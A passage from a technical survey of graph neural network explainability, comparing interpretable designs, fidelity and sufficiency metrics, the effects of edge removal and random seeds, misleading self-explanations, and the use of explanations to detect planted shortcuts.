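| GNNExplainer | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

The di-halo-benzene molecules are a good test because their class depends on both attributes (which halogen atoms the molecule has) and edges (where those atoms sit on a ring). The B-cos network highlighted the halogens and the ring's carbon atoms. Because its explanations score only nodes, they can't show that the network used the distance between the halogens. Generating an explanation took about one millisecond per graph, compared with roughly 300 for GNNExplainer.

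Groß and colleagues trained all their networks with class labels, but their proof covers node embeddings and doesn't involve labels, so the exact decomposition would also hold for a network trained without them. One would still have to choose what to explain. A natural choice is the dot product of a node's embedding with another, fixed embedding. This is a weighted sum of coordinates, so each attribute's contribution to it would be exact too. It is unknown whether unsupervised training would produce equally readable contributions. Groß and colleagues say that the method suits classification and leave other tasks, as well as averaging and attention, to future work.

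### The cost in accuracy

The table compares each design with the most similar model that lacks its interpretable part. For INGENIOUS, that model is the same network without the negative and information losses.

| Design | Task | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| INGENIOUS | Mutag, accuracy | 0.903 | 0.900 |
| DiSeNE, graph convolution | Cora, link prediction | 0.911 | 0.885 |
| DiSeNE, graph convolution | PPI, link prediction | 0.916 | 0.913 |
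| B-cos GNN | NCI1, F1 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| B-cos GNN | MolHIV, F1 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| B-cos GNN | Digits, F1 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

The largest drops in performance are for B-cos GNNs on two datasets of real molecules, NCI1 and MolHIV. On images of digits, the B-cos network outperformed the ordinary GIN, but another table in the paper gives the GIN a score of about 0.90, which would halve the lead.

Designers can often choose how much accuracy to give up for interpretability. In INGENIOUS, a lower target $r$ gives a larger faithfulness gap and slightly lower accuracy. In B-cos GNNs, raising $B$ from 1 to 2 improved both explanations and predictions, with F1 on NCI1 rising from 0.58 to 0.70. Raising $B$ further continued to improve the explanations but slightly hurt predictions on the real molecules.

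Some interpretable designs report no loss at all. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Graph Representation Learning via Graph Pattern Analysis*, sample small subgraphs of seven kinds, such as paths, cycles and cliques, and train a separate GCN on each kind. The embedding of the whole graph is

$$g = \sum_{m=1}^{7} \lambda_m z^{(m)}, \qquad \lambda_m \geq 0, \quad \sum_m \lambda_m = 1$$

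where $z^{(m)}$ is the average embedding of the subgraphs of kind $m$ and $\lambda_m$ is meant to show how much that kind matters. With labels, this model was more accurate than nine others on all eight datasets, for example scoring 78.2% on Proteins against 76.5% for the next best. Without labels, it also beat its competitors at clustering in almost all cases. *Archetypal Graph Generative Models* (2026) similarly reports competitive or better link prediction for GraphHull, a generative model that describes nodes in terms of communities and typical examples.

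These results are evidence against a fixed trade-off, but they don't isolate the effect of interpretability. Wang and colleagues compared their model with other architectures, so the gain may come from sampling subgraphs, which can reveal cycles and cliques that ordinary message passing misses. The weights $\lambda_m$ are also hard to interpret without knowing the lengths of the vectors. Each kind of subgraph has its own GCN, and a GCN that produces longer vectors can make the same contribution with a smaller weight. On Mutag, cycles received a weight of 0.65, which fits the importance of rings in chemistry, but the weight alone doesn't show how much cycles contributed.

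## Checking whether an explanation reflects what the model does

A weight from a self-explaining model and a score from a post hoc explainer both imply that certain inputs matter to the network. To check this, researchers usually change the graph, run the network again and see whether the output responds as the explanation implies.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Let $R$ be the part of a graph $G$ that an explanation selects, and let $G \setminus R$ be the graph without that part. Let $f(G)$ be the probability that the network gives to the class it predicts for the full graph, and let $f(R)$ and $f(G \setminus R)$ be the probabilities it gives to the same class on the changed graphs. The two standard scores are

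$$\text{Fid}^+ = f(G) - f(G \setminus R), \qquad \text{Fid}^- = f(G) - f(R)$$

Fid+ measures how necessary the explanation is, and is high when removing the explanation makes the network much less confident. Fid− measures how sufficient the explanation is, and is near zero when the explanation alone preserves the network's confidence. A good explanation therefore has a high Fid+ and a low Fid−.

Most papers follow this convention, including *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026), but *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Zhang, Betala and Agarwal, 2026) gives the two names the opposite meanings. *HiSE* (2026) uses "fidelity" to mean how often ten classifiers, retrained on only the selected attributes, agree with the original. Below, Fid+ always refers to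 removing the explanation.

The same tests work for an embedding $z$ if a distance replaces the difference in probability:

$$1 - \cos\big(z(G), z(G \setminus R)\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - \cos\big(z(G), z(R)\big)$$

The first should be large and the second small.

Small details of the formula can change which explanation scores best. The earlier example network gives its predicted class the probability $\sigma(3a + 0.1b - 2c)$, where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 1 if the corresponding edge is present. The full graph gives 0.75. If the explanation is edge $a$ alone, removing it lowers the probability to 0.13, so Fid+ is 0.62. Keeping only $a$ raises the probability to 0.95, so Fid− is −0.20, which looks better than the perfect score of 0. Some papers take the absolute value, which makes this an error of 0.20. Adding $c$ to the explanation then reduces the error to 0.02, because the probability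 with both edges is 0.73. The absolute value is better for finding everything the network uses, because it counts evidence against the prediction as well as evidence for it.

Necessity and sufficiency can also conflict. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that checks whether a graph has any edges. In a graph with several edges, any one of them is sufficient for the prediction, but none is necessary, because the others remain without it. An explanation has a necessity above zero only if it includes every edge. A low Fid+ can therefore mean that the explanation is wrong or the graph contains redundant evidence.

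### Graphs unlike the training data

Both scores depend on running the network on graphs that may be unlike any in its training data. A network that classifies molecules is trained on whole molecules. If an explanation keeps 5 bonds out of 30, the network receives a few fragments and many isolated atoms. If its prediction changes, the missing bonds may have been important, or the network may just give erratic predictions on such inputs.

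*Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) warns that a poor fidelity score may reflect this kind of shift, and that the scores can favour redundant explanations. One reason is that an explanation with 90% of the edges leaves a graph close to the original, so its Fid− tends to be good whichever edges it contains. Comparisons between explainers are therefore fair only when their explanations are the same size.

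Better explanations don't remove the problem. Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *NICE*, masked graphs according to the known correct explanation and found that the graph embeddings still moved away from those of the original graphs. They trace this to the masking itself. If edge $e$ carries a share $\eta_e$ of the total squared length of the messages in a layer, and the mask multiplies its message by $\rho_e$, the total falls to at most

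$$1 - \sum_e (1 - \rho_e^2)\,\eta_e$$

of its original value. Halving the messages on edges that carry half of the total, for example, reduces it to 0.625. The later layers then receive weaker signals than those they learned to process, and Luo and colleagues measured a gap that widened from layer to layer.

Their repair replaces part of each message $m$ with noise instead of shrinking it:

$$m_{\text{new}} = \sqrt{\rho}\, m + \sqrt{1 - \rho}\; \epsilon$$

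Here $\epsilon$ has the same length as $m$ and a random direction. If $m$ has length 2 and $\rho$ is 0.25, masking leaves a message of length 0.5. The noisy message has an expected squared length of 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 4 = 4, the same as the original. Across eight benchmarks, an explainer built on this idea found the known explanations with average recall 8.67% above that of the best earlier explainer. The noise corrects the change in scale, but its random directions still differ from the training data.

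Other repairs change the evaluation. Robust Fidelity deletes random subsets of edges instead of all of them at once, which keeps the changed graphs closer to the original. F-Fidelity fine-tunes the network on graphs with edges removed, and GInX-Eval retrains it on them, so that such graphs are no longer unlike its training data. But a retrained network can do well on the selected edges even if the original network didn't use them. The agreement score in *HiSE* has the same weakness.

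Zhang and colleagues move further from the original network by training new networks to concentrate on the nodes that an explainer selected. They then measure how much better these perform than ordinary networks on data unlike the training data. With the correct explanations for a dataset of graphs containing triangles, the gain was between 3.06% and 10.58% when the number of shapes varied. Many explainers scored zero in this setting because the procedure reduced their explanations to a path of three nodes, which occurs almost everywhere. The figures are optimistic, since each is the best result over several test sets. The score measures whether an explainer finds the real causes of a label, so an explainer that correctly reported a network's reliance on a chance pattern would do badly.

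### Two ways to remove an edge

*What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) distinguishes two ways of removing an edge. One is to delete it from the graph, after which the network recomputes all degrees and attention weights. The other is to leave it in place and set its message to zero. Suppose a node averages the messages 3, 6 and 9 from three neighbours, and one removes the edges that carry the 3 and the 6. Deleting those edges gives an average of 9, while setting their messages to zero gives an average of 3.

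| | Network that averages | Network that adds |
|---|---|---|
| All three messages | 6 | 18 |
| Two edges deleted | 9 | 9 |
| Two messages set to zero | 3 | 9 |

In the averaging network, deleting edges and setting their messages to zero change the node's value in opposite directions. The results differ only because deletion raises the remaining message's weight from 1/3 to 1, while zeroing leaves it at 1/3. Di Mauro and colleagues proved that the two interventions agree if extra zeros never change the combined message and the weight on one edge never depends on which others exist. GIN meets both conditions, but GCN and GAT don't because their weights depend on the other edges.

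The same choice arises when an explainer computes its scores, often without the user knowing. GNNExplainer in the PyTorch Geometric library, for instance, masks messages after the network has computed their weights. To find out how much the choice matters, Di Mauro and colleagues computed integrated gradients in two versions, one for each kind of removal, and evaluated each ranking with both kinds. They trained 40 networks for each combination of dataset and architecture.

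For GIN, the two evaluations agreed to within 0.00001, as the theory predicts. In nine of the 11 usable combinations with GCN or GATv2 (a later version of GAT), each ranking did better when the evaluation removed edges in the same way as the explainer had. One of the two exceptions disappeared when Di Mauro and colleagues treated the two messages that cross an edge, one in each direction, as a single unit, and the other eventually disappeared too. An evaluator could therefore reverse the order of two explanations by changing a setting that papers seldom mention.

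Whether to delete an edge or silence it depends on the question. Deletion suits a question about the graph, such as what a paper's embedding in a citation graph would be if it had never cited another paper. Silencing suits a question about the computation, such as how much the message along that citation contributed. A study that reports a fidelity score should state which kind of removal it used.

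### Scores that disagree

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable and Domain Invariant GNNs*, showed that the problem extends to faithfulness scores in general. They wrote the existing scores in a common form. For sufficiency it is

$$\text{Suf}(R) = \mathbb{E}_{G'}\big[\,d\big(f(G), f(G')\big)\big]$$

where $d$ measures the change in output and $G'$ is the graph after a random change to everything outside $R$. Necessity is the same average with changes inside $R$. Each published score corresponds to a choice of $d$ and of the allowed changes. They proved that two choices of allowed changes can give the same explanation scores as far apart as the scale permits.

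Whether an explanation looks sufficient can depend on whether the test deletes nodes or only edges. Suppose a classifier checks whether every node in a graph has at least one edge, and the explanation for a triangle consists of one edge and the two nodes it joins. Deleting the third node leaves the prediction unchanged, so the explanation looks sufficient. If the test deletes only that node's edges, the node becomes isolated, the prediction changes and the explanation looks insufficient.

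The experiments support the proof less strongly. On one artificial dataset, Azzolin, Longa and colleagues compared three models that select part of the graph. CIGA scored 85 and LECI scored 83 when the test could replace the rest of the graph with part of another graph, but CIGA scored 86 and LECI scored 88 when the test only deleted edges. This reversal could be due to chance, because CIGA's score of 85 had a spread of 9 points across five runs.

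Fid+ doesn't penalise an explanation for including irrelevant links. For example, when a one-layer GNN runs on a chain of nodes, only the first link can affect the first node's output. An explanation containing just that link has the same Fid+ as one containing the entire chain, because removing either one disconnects the first node. Deleting a random fraction of the explanation instead doesn't fix this, because the relevant link is equally likely to be deleted in both cases.

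Their remedy is to delete a fixed number of edges from the explanation. If only one edge is relevant, deleting one at random removes it half the time from an explanation with two edges, but only a tenth of the time from one with ten. Enlarging GSAT's explanations from the top 30% of edges to the top 90% raised the usual random-deletion score slightly, from 18 to 21, but lowered the new score from 54 to 34.

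Single-number faithfulness scores also need care, because their maximum may not be 1. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues define the degree of necessity as $1 - e^{-q}$, where $q$ is the share of changes to the explanation that alter the predicted class. If every change alters the class, this equals $1 - e^{-1}$, or 0.63, not 1 as they write. Their degree of sufficiency is $e^{-q}$, with $q$ calculated from changes outside the explanation, and it never falls below 0.37. Their overall faithfulness score is the harmonic mean of the two, so it can't exceed 0.77.

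Perfect faithfulness isn't a sensible target for an ordinary GNN either. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues proved that if a network loses no information when it combines messages, the only completely sufficient and necessary explanation is the node's whole computation graph. This is true for any weights, so such an explanation reveals nothing about what the network has learned. The same reasoning should apply even more strongly to embeddings, because a small change to the graph can leave the predicted class the same but must change an embedding that preserves all the information. A good explanation should therefore preserve the embedding much better than a random selection of the same size does.

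### Different seeds, different explanations

An explanation can also change even when the data stays the same. In *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026) trained GCN, GAT and GIN networks to distinguish two kinds of random graph with 300 nodes. Erdős–Rényi graphs have edges between random pairs of nodes. Barabási–Albert graphs grow one node at a time, and each new node is more likely to connect to nodes that already have many edges, which produces a few hubs. Every node had four attributes: its degree, its neighbours' average degree, its clustering coefficient and its core number. The core number is the largest $k$ for which the node belongs to a subgraph where every node has at least $k$ neighbours.

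All the GNNs reached 100% accuracy, but the importance that GNNExplainer gave to each attribute changed with the architecture, the number of layers, the embedding size and the random seed. Only clustering had a consistently low score. The scores were again unstable in a second task, where every GNN perfectly classified graphs based on randomised versions of four real networks, including the Internet and US airports.

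Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov also object that degree often wasn't the most important attribute, although the two kinds of graph differ mainly in how degrees are distributed. This objection is weaker, because the networks average over nodes before they classify, and with about three edges per node, the average degree is close to 6 in both kinds of graph. The average core number does differ, because practically every node in such a Barabási–Albert graph has core number 3, while roughly four in five nodes in the Erdős–Rényi graphs should have core number 4. A network could classify the graphs from core numbers alone, so a high score for this attribute may be right.

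The effect of the seed is harder to explain away, but it has two possible causes. Each new seed meant training a new network, which may have learned to use different attributes. GNNExplainer may also have produced a different explanation for a network that worked the same way. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov say that either or both could be the cause, and their experiment can't separate them.

Other experiments show that an explainer's output can vary even when the input and network stay the same. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) describes the appropriate test, which is to run the explainer repeatedly under these conditions and average the similarity between pairs of explanations. *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* (2025) ran GNNExplainer five times and found its explanations unstable. When Di Mauro and colleagues restarted GNNExplainer on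 a fixed network, the rankings often correlated only weakly. Even in longer runs, the rankings hadn't settled after 1,600 rounds of optimisation.

Networks trained from different seeds probably differ too. *GRAFT* (2026), a method for finding the attributes that a whole network relies on, compared its selections across such networks. It measured overlap as the number of attributes selected for both networks divided by the number selected for either. The overlap was 0.90 for GCNs on Cora but 0.11 for GATs on Citeseer. *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) also found substantial differences between networks trained from different seeds. It criticises earlier tests for training one network and varying only the explainer's seed, and it varies the network's seed as well.

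Varying both the trained network and the explainer run gives a fairer average but mixes two causes of disagreement between explanations. One could separate them by training, say, five networks and running the explainer five times on each. Disagreement among runs on the same network comes from the explainer, and any further disagreement between networks comes from the networks.

If two networks rely on different attributes, their explanations should differ, so only the differences that come from the explainer are errors. Stability also doesn't prove that an explanation is right. *GRAFT* points out that a method that always selects the most frequent attributes has a perfect overlap of 1.00, even though it never uses the network.

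### Explanations that only signal the answer

Self-explaining models can give misleading explanations for a reason unrelated to random seeds. These models have an extractor, which selects part of the graph, and a classifier, which makes a prediction from the selected part. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) showed in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* that the selected part may not be the reason for the prediction, because the extractor sees the whole graph and can use its selection as a signal to the classifier.

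In the main example, each graph contains red and blue nodes with random edges between them, plus one green node and one violet node without any edges. The task is to decide whether there are more blue nodes than red ones. An extractor can count the red and blue nodes, then select the violet node if there are more blue nodes and the green node otherwise. The classifier only has to check which colour it received. This model is always right, and its explanation is always the green or violet node. Since both occur in every graph, they can't be the reason for any prediction. The explanation never includes the red and blue nodes, which determine the prediction.

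The theorem generalises this example. Suppose that every graph contains the same set of nodes, one for each class, that the true label is a fixed function of the graph, and that the extractor marks each node as selected or not. Then five published designs, including GSAT, can reach the lowest possible expected loss with explanations that each consist of just one of these nodes.

The proof for GSAT uses the information loss that INGENIOUS borrowed, applied here to nodes. With a target of 0.7, each selected node adds 0.36 to the loss and the others add nothing. The model has to select at least one node, so the minimum loss is 0.36. Selecting only the green or violet node achieves this minimum, and the classification loss is zero because the prediction is always right. A faithful explanation that selected 20 red and blue nodes would have an information loss of 7.13. The information loss is meant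 to keep explanations short, but here it is lower for the misleading explanation than for the faithful one.

The five designs can also swap the roles of green and violet without losing accuracy, so two equally accurate models may give the same explanation for opposite predictions. A second theorem extends the result from single nodes to subgraphs no larger than the true explanation.

Standard tests can miss that an explanation omits the nodes the model relies on. Suppose a graph has five red nodes, four blue nodes and one green node, and the model's extractor selects the green node as the explanation. Computing Fid− means keeping only the green node and running the model again. With no red or blue nodes left, blue is still not in the majority, so the extractor selects green again. The prediction is unchanged, and the explanation appears perfectly sufficient. A test that deletes only edges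 also misses the problem, because deleting edges doesn't change the node counts the model uses.

The Extension Sufficiency Test (EST) of Azzolin, Teso and colleagues looks for the worst case among all the graphs between the explanation and the full graph:

$$\text{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(f(G), f(G')\big)$$

Here $f$ is the output of the whole model, which selects a new explanation for each $G'$. In the example, one such graph has the green and violet nodes, all four blue nodes and three of the red ones. Blue nodes now outnumber red ones, so the extractor selects violet. The prediction changes even though the green node is still there, which shows that the explanation was not sufficient. There are too many such graphs to check them all, so the test tries only a limited number, 50 in the main experiments.

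Azzolin, Teso and colleagues also showed that someone can deliberately plant misleading explanations with little or no loss of accuracy. They used such explanations to check which tests detect them. The table gives the percentage of these explanations that each test rejected, as a range over three architectures. MNISTsp contains handwritten digits converted to graphs, and SST2P contains sentences labelled as positive or negative, each with an added comma and full stop.

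| Test | Red and blue nodes | MNISTsp | Mutag | SST2P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fid+ | 15–27 | 38–58 | 4–5 | 9–44 |
| Fid− | 12–32 | 65–93 | 21–70 | 8–51 |
| Random edge deletion outside the explanation | 0–11 | 99 | 70–75 | 4–14 |
| Replacing the rest of the graph | 0–3 | 99 | 99 | 7–14 |
| EST | 48–49 | 100 | 94–97 | 49–62 |

On Mutag, Fid+ accepted about 95% of the bad explanations. Removing a signal from the graph can change the prediction even when the signal isn't the reason for it, so a necessity score such as Fid+ is unsuitable here. EST was the only test that did reasonably well on all four datasets, but it still missed about half of the bad explanations for the red and blue nodes, probably because removing nodes at random seldom reverses a clear majority. With more attempts per graph, it rejected about 65% of them.

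A high rejection rate doesn't make a test good on its own, since a test that rejected every explanation would score 100. In a separate experiment, the test that replaces the rest of the graph also rejected explanations that contained everything relevant, while EST accepted them. EST can still reject a good explanation, because one strange graph among those it tries is enough to change the prediction. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues accept this risk because they would rather reject some good explanations than trust bad ones. EST can't detect when an explanation includes irrelevant parts of the graph. An explanation that contains the whole graph always passes, because there is nothing left to change.

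The theorem proves only that misleading explanations are possible, so Azzolin, Teso and colleagues also trained models normally, with settings that encourage small explanations, and inspected some of the explanations. SMGNN and DIR are two other self-explaining designs.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy (%) | Rejected by EST (%) | What the examples highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue nodes | SMGNN | 98.9 | 86.8 | Green and violet nodes |
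| MNISTsp | SMGNN | 86.8 | 99.5 | Background pixels |
| MNISTsp | GSAT | 94.7 | 2.4 | The digit |
| Mutag | GSAT | 80.6 | 64.5 | Single atoms with little link to the class |
| SST2P | DIR | 82.5 | 49.5 | Punctuation and common words |
| SST2P | SMGNN | 83.0 | 4.3 | Emotional words |
| SST2P | GSAT | 84.0 | 0.0 | The entire sentence |

The failure does occur without anyone intending it, but not always. SMGNN gave misleading explanations for digits and sensible ones for sentences, and a user could not have detected the problem from its accuracy. The theorem doesn't cover DIR, because DIR always selects a fixed share of the nodes. DIR still showed the same failure when that share was very small, so the failure can also happen outside the theorem's conditions.

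### Checks on networks trained without labels

Nearly all of this evidence comes from networks that predict labels. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*, included two that learn without them in a benchmark published in May 2026. One is GraphMAE, and the other is BGRL, which learns to predict its own embeddings of an altered copy of the graph. For each test node, they used gradients to rank the edges within two steps and took the top 10% as the explanation. They combined the two fidelity scores into a harmonic mean,

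$$\text{char} = \frac{2\,\text{Fid}^+ (1 - \text{Fid}^-)}{\text{Fid}^+ + (1 - \text{Fid}^-)}$$

and subtracted the result for randomly chosen edges. If the gradients give a Fid+ of 0.2 and a Fid− of 0.1, the mean is 0.33. If random edges give 0.1 and 0.3, it is 0.18, and the advantage is 0.15, which they report as 15. The random baseline is valuable because random deletions also produce unfamiliar graphs, so part of that effect cancels out.

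| Network | Training | Cora | Citeseer | WikiCS | Elec-Computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | with labels | 11.6 | 5.4 | 23.7 | 16.1 |
| GAT | with labels | 11.3 | 3.4 | 25.8 | 8.1 |
| GraphSAGE | with labels | 30.2 | 12.0 | 51.8 | 25.7 |
| BGRL | without labels | 14.2 | 9.0 | 20.1 | 18.2 |
| GraphMAE | without labels | 12.8 | 6.6 | 25.4 | 9.1 |

Gradients beat random edge selection for every network here, and the two unsupervised networks did about as well as GCN and GAT. GraphSAGE's lead suggests that the architecture matters more than the labels. GFT, a model pretrained on many graphs, had the highest average over all eight datasets, 31.3. A network that relies a little on each of many edges can't lose much when 10% of them disappear, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the gradients are wrong.

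These scores are also weak evidence about the embeddings, because Guo and colleagues adapted each unsupervised network to predict labels and then explained its predictions. An edge that changes the embedding in a direction that doesn't affect the prediction would count as unimportant.

It is less clear whether misleading explanations can arise in an unsupervised edge selector such as INGENIOUS. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues studied only models with a label loss, so what follows is inference. The necessary ingredient is present, because INGENIOUS computes each edge's weight from node embeddings of the full graph. Suppose every graph contains the same isolated edge, and the selector gives it a weight of 0.9 if there is a triangle elsewhere in the graph and 0.5 if there isn't. The encoder multiplies the message on that edge by its weight, so the final embedding records the triangle through an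 edge that has nothing to do with it. (In a large graph the selector would need another route for this information, since its three-layer encoder can't reach a separate part of the graph. An edge within three steps of the triangle would serve.)

The theorem itself doesn't carry over. A label loss for two classes requires only two signals, but a contrastive loss has to separate every graph in a batch from all the others. Ten edges with two possible weights each could in principle supply enough signals (1,024), but the selector would have to learn a much more complex code. INGENIOUS also adds separate noise to the weights of its two views, which would disrupt a code that relied on small differences between weights. With a target weight of 0.7, most edges still carry messages, so the encoder can distinguish many graphs directly and a code would help less.

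These soft weights also make a partial failure more plausible than a complete one. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues found that information from unselected parts of the graph leaks into a self-explaining model's output when those parts keep some weight. Pooling mainly over the selected part improved faithfulness in 10 of 15 cases. Setting the unselected weights to exactly zero was riskier and cut GSAT's accuracy on one dataset from 92% to 53%. In INGENIOUS, every node keeps its attributes and most edges keep some weight, so the highest-weighted edges are probably only part of what shapes the embedding.

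The faithfulness gap can't settle the matter, because it relies on fixed weights. A version of EST for embeddings would let them change:

$$\max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} \Big(1 - \cos\big(z(G), z(G')\big)\Big)$$

The selector would have to compute new weights for every $G'$. Almost any deletion moves an embedding a little, so the result would have to be compared with results for random selections of the same size. Running the test again with the original weights would show how much of the change comes from the selector. If deleting low-weight edges moved the embedding much further with new weights than with the original ones, those edges would be acting through the selector, and the explanation would miss their effect.

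## Using explanations to find and fix faults

Even an imperfect explanation is useful if it helps someone debug a network. Debugging means detecting a fault, locating its cause and repairing it, and an explanation that helps with one of these steps may not help with the others. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) sorts faults by origin into defects in the training data, in the model itself (such as weights that a coding error has reset) and in the inputs the model receives after training. Work on GNNs has concentrated on one kind of data defect, the shortcut, which is an input feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but isn't a sound reason for it.

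### Planting a fault and looking for it

The usual way to test a fault detector is to plant a fault. In *BAGEL*, an early benchmark for GNN explainers, Rathee, Anand and colleagues (2022) did this by adding edges to a citation graph. They gave each node that a trained GNN had misclassified ten new edges, called decoys, to training nodes of its true class, then retrained the network. On Cora, a GCN now correctly classified 79 of its 88 former mistakes, and a GAT 85 of 86. For these nodes, Rathee and colleagues checked how many of the ten decoys were among an explainer's 20 top-ranked nodes.

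GNNExplainer found 84% of the decoys for the GCN and 88% for the GAT. Plain gradients found 46% and 58%, and integrated gradients found 32% and 49%.

The changed prediction is good evidence that the network used the decoys, and many tests on artificial graphs lack such evidence. But it doesn't show that the network needed all ten. If four were enough to change the prediction, an explainer that returned only those four would score 40%. A GNN on Cora should also use links to papers of the same class, so the decoys aren't shortcuts in the ordinary sense. The test therefore measures whether an explainer recovers influential edges, which is only part of detecting a fault. Rathee and colleagues advise using the test with care, since additions that change a prediction aren't always easy to find.

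*GRAFT*, published in May 2026, plants an attribute and looks for it in a summary of the whole network. The method has four stages:

1. For each class, select ten nodes whose embeddings are as different from one another as possible. The first is the node nearest the class average, and each later one is the node farthest from those already selected.
2. Use integrated gradients to score how much each attribute of these nodes contributes to the network's score for the class.
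3. Average the absolute values of the scores over the ten nodes and rank the attributes. The ranking is the class's profile.
4. Have a language model turn the top 15 attributes into a short description of the class.

The planted attribute is 1 for 95% of the nodes in a target class and for 5% of all other nodes. The test is to train a new network on this data and check where the attribute ranks in the target class's profile. It ranked first in nine of the 11 combinations of dataset and architecture. It ranked second or third in the other two, GCNs on Actor and Squirrel, where attributes matter less to the network. Each result comes from a single random seed, and the test covered only GCN and GAT.

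This shortcut is easy to find. If Cora's seven classes were equally large, 76% of the papers with the attribute would belong to the target class, and few ordinary words are likely to be so common in one class and so rare in the others. *GRAFT* acknowledges that counting the most common attributes in each class, without using the network, would also have found it. Counting does well in other tests too. When a GCN on Cora received only 20 attributes, it scored 0.793 with *GRAFT*'s selection, 0.773 with the most frequent words and 0.153 with random ones. The gap between *GRAFT* and counting was wider for a GraphSAGE network on Amazon Computers, where the scores were 0.541 and 0.459.

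A further test on Cora suggests that frequency may also influence *GRAFT*'s own ranking. The planted attribute stayed in the top 20 even when 60% of the target class and 40% of the other papers had it. If the classes were equal in size, only 20% of the papers with this attribute would belong to the target class, compared with 14% of all papers, so the attribute is a weak clue to the class. *GRAFT* interprets the high ranking as a sign that the network still relied on the attribute. But integrated gradients, as used here, gives an attribute a score of zero on any node that lacks it. An attribute that half the papers have can therefore get a nonzero score on many of the ten nodes, while most words get one on very few.

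Across the 11 combinations, the planted attribute also appeared in the profiles of 29 of the 44 classes it didn't mark, including all four on Actor. *GRAFT* explains this as the network relying on the attribute beyond the target class. That may be right, but a profile built from absolute values can't show whether an attribute counts for a class or against it. The planted attribute would also appear in these profiles if the network had learned that it indicates a different class.

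The choice of nodes probably adds to the effect. If 5% of a class has the attribute, ten nodes drawn at random include at least one such node 40% of the time. *GRAFT* is designed to pick unusual nodes, and a paper with another class's marker is likely to be unusual. Keeping the signs of the scores would make these profiles much easier to read.

### Whether a person would notice

In both tests, the researchers knew what they had planted. *GRAFT* suggests that a practitioner inspect each profile and flag any important attribute with no clear relation to the class. The practitioner would notice a meaningless marker this way, but could easily miss a shortcut with a plausible name.

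Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested three types of explanation on image models that verifiably relied on a planted signal. The explanations were ineffective at detecting the signal when the user didn't know what to look for, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some also indicated a shortcut in models that didn't use one. However, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explainers may detect unknown shortcuts.

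Seeing that a model relies on a shortcut may not change people's decisions about it. In the 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a model that recognises dog breeds. Participants saw images, predictions and heat maps, then rated their willingness to recommend the model for sale from 1 to 5. With heat maps made using plain gradients, the median rating was 4 for a normal model and 2 for one that relied on the background. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both. Most participants noticed that the faulty model's heat maps highlighted the wrong part of the image, but some recommended it anyway. Participants rejected a model trained on wrong labels more firmly, mainly because its predictions were visibly wrong.

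User studies of GNN explanations have mostly not measured whether the explanations help people find or fix faults. Twenty machine learning researchers and practitioners rated explanations for *GraphXAIN* (2024) on qualities such as trust, satisfaction and convincingness. Participants in *Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) chose the best explanation of why a film review was positive or negative. For *Multi-objective Explanations of GNN Predictions* (2021), people rated how well a subgraph reproduced a prediction. A convincing explanation of a faulty network could score well in the first two studies, and might be worse than no explanation.

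The human ratings for *GRAFT* have a similar problem. Annotators rated its 34 class descriptions highly, with average accuracy between 4.38 and 4.79 out of 5 depending on the dataset. More than 93% of all ratings were 4 or 5, and agreement between annotators was barely better than chance. *GRAFT* attributes the low agreement to the lack of variation in the ratings, which is reasonable. But the annotators saw the class name and its top five attributes, so they could judge whether a description suited the class but not whether it suited the network. Including descriptions made from shuffled attributes would have shown whether annotators could tell them from the real ones.

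### Faults that nobody planted

Wang and Shen (2022), in *GNNInterpreter*, found a real fault with an explanation and then confirmed it. Their method builds a new graph $G$ that is typical of what a network looks for in class $c$, by maximising

$$\phi_c(G) + \mu \cos\big(\psi(G), \bar{\psi}_c\big)$$

where $\phi_c$ is the network's score for the class, $\psi(G)$ is the graph's embedding and $\bar{\psi}_c$ is the average embedding of the class's training graphs. The second term keeps the result realistic. Without it, the graph for mutagenic molecules had an even higher score but no longer contained the NO₂ groups that distinguish the class.

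Wang and Shen applied the method to a GCN that recognised coloured motifs in artificial graphs with 99.64% accuracy. For a motif called House-X, the method generated a graph that wasn't a House-X, yet the network gave it a probability of 1 of being one. After comparing this graph with the true motif, they guessed that the network relied only on how many neighbours of other colours each node had. They drew eight other motifs that satisfied this rule and attached each to the same 5,000 graphs. The network classified between 55% and 88% of these graphs as House-X, depending on the motif, compared with 99.8% for the true motif.

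Test accuracy was high despite the fault because the test data contained no lookalike motifs. The explanation suggested which new graphs to try, and testing the model on them confirmed the fault. All nine motifs satisfied the rule, so the experiment doesn't show that the rule is exactly right. Motifs that slightly broke the rule would have tested that.

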